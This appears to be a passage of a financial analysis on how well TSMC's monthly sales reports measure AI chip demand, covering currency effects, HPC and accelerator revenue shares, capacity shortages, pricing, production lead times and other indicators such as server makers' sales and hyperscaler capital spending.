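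A comparison of sales with guidance doesn't depend on the previous year, but analysts should use the actual exchange rate as the quarter goes on. The dollar ended November at NT$32.946, above the NT$31.8 that TSMC assumed. If it averages NT$32.6 over the quarter, the top of the guidance range will be NT$1,770 billion instead of NT$1,727 billion, and two more months of sales at October's level would no longer be enough to exceed it.

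The November 2026 report, due on 10 December, could easily lead to another misleading headline, because sales in November 2025 were NT$343.6 billion, well below the October 2025 figure. To reach the midpoint of its guidance at the assumed exchange rate, TSMC needs to average NT$554 billion a month. If it sold that much in November 2026, sales would be down 5.6% from October, but year-on-year growth would rise to 61%.

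## How much TSMC's total says about AI chips

Even after adjustment for base and currency effects, the growth rate covers everything TSMC sells. To estimate AI chip growth from it, an analyst needs to know AI's share of revenue and how fast the rest is growing. TSMC discloses only some of this information and doesn't publish any of it monthly.

### What TSMC discloses about AI

The HPC share, which TSMC publishes each quarter, is the most regular figure. The 2026 figures below come from TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and from 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the October call. The 2025 figures come from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and 3DTested's *TSMC posts record quarter results*.

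| Quarter | HPC share of revenue | HPC, change on previous quarter | Smartphone share of revenue | Smartphones, change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 57% | about 0% | 30% | +19% |
| Q4 2025 | 55% | +4% | 32% | +11% |
| Q1 2026 | 61% | +20% | 26% | −11% |
| Q2 2026 | 66% | +20% | 22% | −4% |
| Q3 2026 | 68% | +22% | 21% | +10% |

HPC even includes cheap PC processors and game-console chips, as 3DTested points out.

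TSMC also has a narrower category for AI accelerators. On its January 2025 earnings call, it defined them as graphics processors and custom chips for training and running AI in data centres, plus the controller chips for their high-bandwidth memory. It reports their share of revenue only for whole years. In January 2026, TSMC said the share for 2025 was "high-teens percent". If that means 18%, accelerators brought in about US$22 billion of the year's US$122 billion.

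At the same time, TSMC forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by an average of mid-to-high fifties percent a year from 2024 to 2029. In July, Wei declined to update the number but called growth "stronger than what we said before". TSMC gave the same forecast in October, according to *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, AlphaSense's summary of the call.

The accelerator share leaves out other chips that AI data centres need, such as general-purpose processors (CPUs) and networking chips. In October TSMC named both as sources of AI demand, separately from accelerators. With these chips included, AI probably made up between 18% of TSMC's 2025 revenue and the 58% that came from HPC.

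### From total growth to AI growth

Growth in the total is a weighted average:

total growth = s × AI growth + (1 − s) × growth of everything else

Here s is AI's share of revenue a year earlier. Solving for AI growth gives:

AI growth = (total growth − (1 − s) × growth of everything else) ÷ s

In October 2026, TSMC's sales grew by about 52% from a year earlier in US dollars. August's growth was 53.3% in NT dollars, or about 43% in US dollars if the exchange rate had the same effect as over the whole third quarter. The table shows how fast accelerator sales must have grown if s is 18%, under different assumptions about the rest of TSMC's sales.

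| Growth of everything else | Implied accelerator growth, August 2026 | Implied accelerator growth, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 216% | 266% |
| 20% | 148% | 198% |
| 35% | 79% | 129% |

The October total is therefore consistent with accelerator sales having anywhere from slightly more than doubled to more than tripled. TSMC's other revenue was over four times as large as its accelerator revenue in 2025, so each extra percentage point of growth in other revenue lowers the estimate of AI growth by about 4.6 points. The uncertainty in s matters less, since using 17% or 19% moves the middle October estimate by about ten points.

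Quarterly results narrow the range because they include HPC's share of revenue. TSMC's revenue rose from US$33.10 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to US$46.72 billion a year later. Based on the published shares, HPC revenue grew by 68%, from about US$18.9 billion to US$31.8 billion, while all other revenue grew by only about 5%. Smartphone revenue was roughly flat. HPC accounted for about 95% of the year's increase (92% to 98%, allowing for rounding in the shares).

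The best argument for using the monthly report to gauge demand for AI chips is that if sales of chips for phones, cars and household electronics barely grow, nearly all the growth in the total comes from the category that includes AI. Wei went further in July, when an analyst asked what was driving TSMC's higher spending and sales forecasts. He answered, "It's all AI related, everything."

Accelerators are still hard to isolate. If they made up 18% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, other HPC chips made up 39%. Accelerator revenue would then have grown by about 173% over the year if revenue from the other HPC chips grew by 20%, and by 130% if it grew by 40%. Accelerator revenue would have grown by only 57%, in line with TSMC's long-term forecast, if revenue from the other HPC chips grew by 74%. That is possible, because some of them are CPUs and networking chips for AI data centres,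 but the accelerator figure would then leave out much of the growth in AI demand.

### The records of August and October 2026

Analysts credited August's record revenue to AI demand and new smartphones (Chang and Kao, 2026, *TSMC posts record monthly revenue for August on strong AI demand*). The explanations for October's record were similar, and 황 also described the rapid increase in 2-nanometre production.

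The third-quarter results offer a partial test of the explanation for August's sales. HPC accounted for about four-fifths of the increase in sales from the second quarter and smartphones for roughly an eighth, so both contributed, but AI and the rest of HPC contributed far more. New phones arrive every autumn, which helps explain why August's sales were higher than July's, but not why they were 53% higher than in August 2025, since phone revenue for the quarter was no higher than a year before.

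Phones and HPC chips both use TSMC's new 2-nanometre process, so an analyst who lists "AI, iPhones and 2-nanometre" as three separate sources of demand is counting some of the same chips twice. The process's share of wafer revenue rose from 3% in the second quarter to 8% in the third. If wafers bring in about 85% of TSMC's revenue, sales of 2-nanometre wafers rose by roughly NT$70 billion, close to a third of the quarter's total increase. October may have had a similar mix, but TSMC won't publish a breakdown for the fourth quarter until January 2027, and even that won't separate October from the other two months.

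AI can also get the credit for growth that came from phones. In the third quarter of 2025, sales rose 6% from the previous quarter in NT dollars, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. HPC revenue was flat, while phone chip revenue rose 19%, which 3DTested attributed mainly to the iPhone 17. 3DTested's headline nonetheless featured "skyrocketing" AI and HPC demand.

November 2025 is harder to interpret. Sales fell 6.5% from October, and *AI demand drives TSMC to third-highest monthly revenue* (Chen and Chen) reported that demand for AI chips had offset weakening orders for phones and other consumer electronics. But over the whole fourth quarter, phone revenue rose 11% and HPC revenue only 4%. November's total is consistent with phone sales having peaked in October and then dropped, but also with phone customers ordering less in November while TSMC was still delivering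 their earlier orders.

### Sales when the factories are full

When customers want more than TSMC can make, the unmet demand leaves no trace in its revenue.

TSMC says it has been short of capacity throughout 2026. In January Wei called capacity "very tight" and said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck. In July he said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. When an analyst asked whether demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips exceeded supply by 30% to 50%, or by more, Wei gave no number but described "a very big gap". *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported that the gap was still large by October, and that Wei couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded. The shortage extends to CPUs for AI agents, according to 东方财富网's *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲 AI智能体的CPU需求远超目前供应能力* (2026).

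A queue of this kind can hide a fall in demand. If orders exceed capacity by 30%, they can drop by 23% before any production line stands idle. If they exceed it by 50%, they can drop by a third. Customers would notice a shorter wait, but TSMC's monthly sales would not change.

Customers in the queue may also be asking for more than they need, since a company that fears a shortage has reason to order extra. Wei joked in July that he believed every customer's figure, but that all the truths added together were "not a truth". TSMC therefore checks the progress of AI data centres to make sure its chips don't end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to examine construction and power supply at American sites, and it was satisfied with what they found. TSMC has an interest in describing demand as strong, but it is also spending more than US$60 billion this year on the assumption that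 the demand is real.

When its factories are full, TSMC can still increase sales by adding capacity, charging more or making more expensive chips. Wafer shipments give a rough idea of how much growth comes from volume. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) lists shipments of 15.0 million wafers in 2025, 16% more than in 2024. Revenue in US dollars grew by 35.9%, so revenue per wafer rose by about 17%, and the increase in shipments explains only about half of the year's growth. In the fourth quarter of 2025, shipments fell 3.0% from the previous quarter while dollar revenue rose 1.9%.

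Revenue per wafer isn't the same as price. Newer generations cost more to make and sell for more, and advanced packaging grew from about 8% of revenue in 2024 to slightly over 10% in 2025. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but it has said a good deal about them this year:

- In January its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said pricing would remain "strategic, not opportunistic".
- In June Wei promised not to raise prices arbitrarily, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電魏哲家打包票「不亂漲價」 AI瓶頸首重電力與半導體產能* (2026).
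- In July he ruled out sudden increases of four or five times, which he said customers could not survive.
- In October he said prices depended on the technology and the place of production, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

TSMC may still be raising prices steadily. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain came away from the October call thinking that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly. Gross margin rose from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 66.4% a year later, even though new 2-nanometre lines were reducing it. TSMC has attributed this year's margin gains mainly to lower costs and fuller factories, and partly to the exchange rate, but higher prices may well have contributed.

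New capacity will affect the monthly figures in 2027. TSMC expects to more than double its annual capacity for 2-nanometre chips, and a new 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, should start production in the first half of the year. Sales could then jump because TSMC has begun to fill orders that were already waiting, even if demand has not grown.

Doubters think these problems make the report a poor measure of AI demand. Defenders can reply that it is still useful for estimating how much AI hardware will soon exist, because output matters more than unmet orders for that estimate, and TSMC's sales follow output closely, apart from changes in price and product mix.

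### From an order to a working data centre

TSMC's sales also come partway through a long process. The durations below are rough and vary by product, except for the planning time, which TSMC gave in January.

| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Customer and TSMC plan the chip and its capacity | at least two to three years ahead |
| TSMC makes the processor wafers | three to five months |
| Packaging with memory, and testing | one to two months |
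| Assembly and testing of servers and racks | one to two months |
| Delivery, installation and start-up | one month to several |

Memory makers produce the high-bandwidth memory separately, and it must be ready when packaging begins. A memory shortage can therefore delay the completion of processors.

TSMC records a sale when it hands over the chips, which can be as soon as the wafer is finished if an outside company packages them, or a month or two later if TSMC does. At the end of September 2026, TSMC held inventory worth 82 days of production costs, which is consistent with a manufacturing process that takes months.

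October's sales therefore came mostly from wafers that TSMC started between spring and midsummer, and many of the chips won't be running in a data centre until early 2027. If a cloud company cancelled a project today, TSMC's sales would change little for several months. A data centre waiting for electricity wouldn't reduce them at first either, because its chips would sit in a warehouse.

### What other figures add

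Three Taiwanese companies, Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta and Wistron, assemble many of the world's AI servers, and they publish monthly sales under the same rule as TSMC. Their figures show whether chips are moving on to server assembly. If TSMC's sales kept rising for several months while theirs stalled, chips would probably be piling up or waiting for other parts. But server makers' revenue can include components that they buy and pass on, so higher memory prices can raise it even if they ship no more servers. Hon Hai's revenue also includes iPhone assembly.

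Taiwan publishes its export figures at about the same time as TSMC's monthly revenue reports. EconoTimes reported that October's exports were worth US$96.76 billion, 58.9% more than a year earlier, and that exports of electronic components rose 61.4%. These figures are in US dollars, which avoids the currency problem, but they are weak confirmation of TSMC's sales because electronic components include TSMC's own chips. Exports of computers and servers, which Taiwan counts separately, are more informative, as is the breakdown by destination.

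Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue leaves out phones and cars, so it is a much purer measure of AI demand than TSMC's total. But it includes Nvidia's large profit margin and its networking equipment, and it misses Google's TPUs and other competing chips. If Nvidia raised its prices, its revenue would increase without any change at TSMC.

The research group Epoch AI estimates the combined computing power of the AI chips sold. This can grow considerably faster than TSMC's revenue because each new generation of chips usually does more calculations per dollar. The estimates depend partly on companies' sales figures and analysts' guesses, and they arrive later than TSMC's monthly reports.

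Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta is the measure closest to the source of demand. These companies report it every quarter and usually say what they expect to spend next. The totals include land, buildings and power equipment, so they can't be converted directly into chip purchases. But if AI demand weakened, these companies would probably cut their spending plans first. The queue of orders at TSMC would then get shorter, and its monthly sales might be among the last figures to fall.
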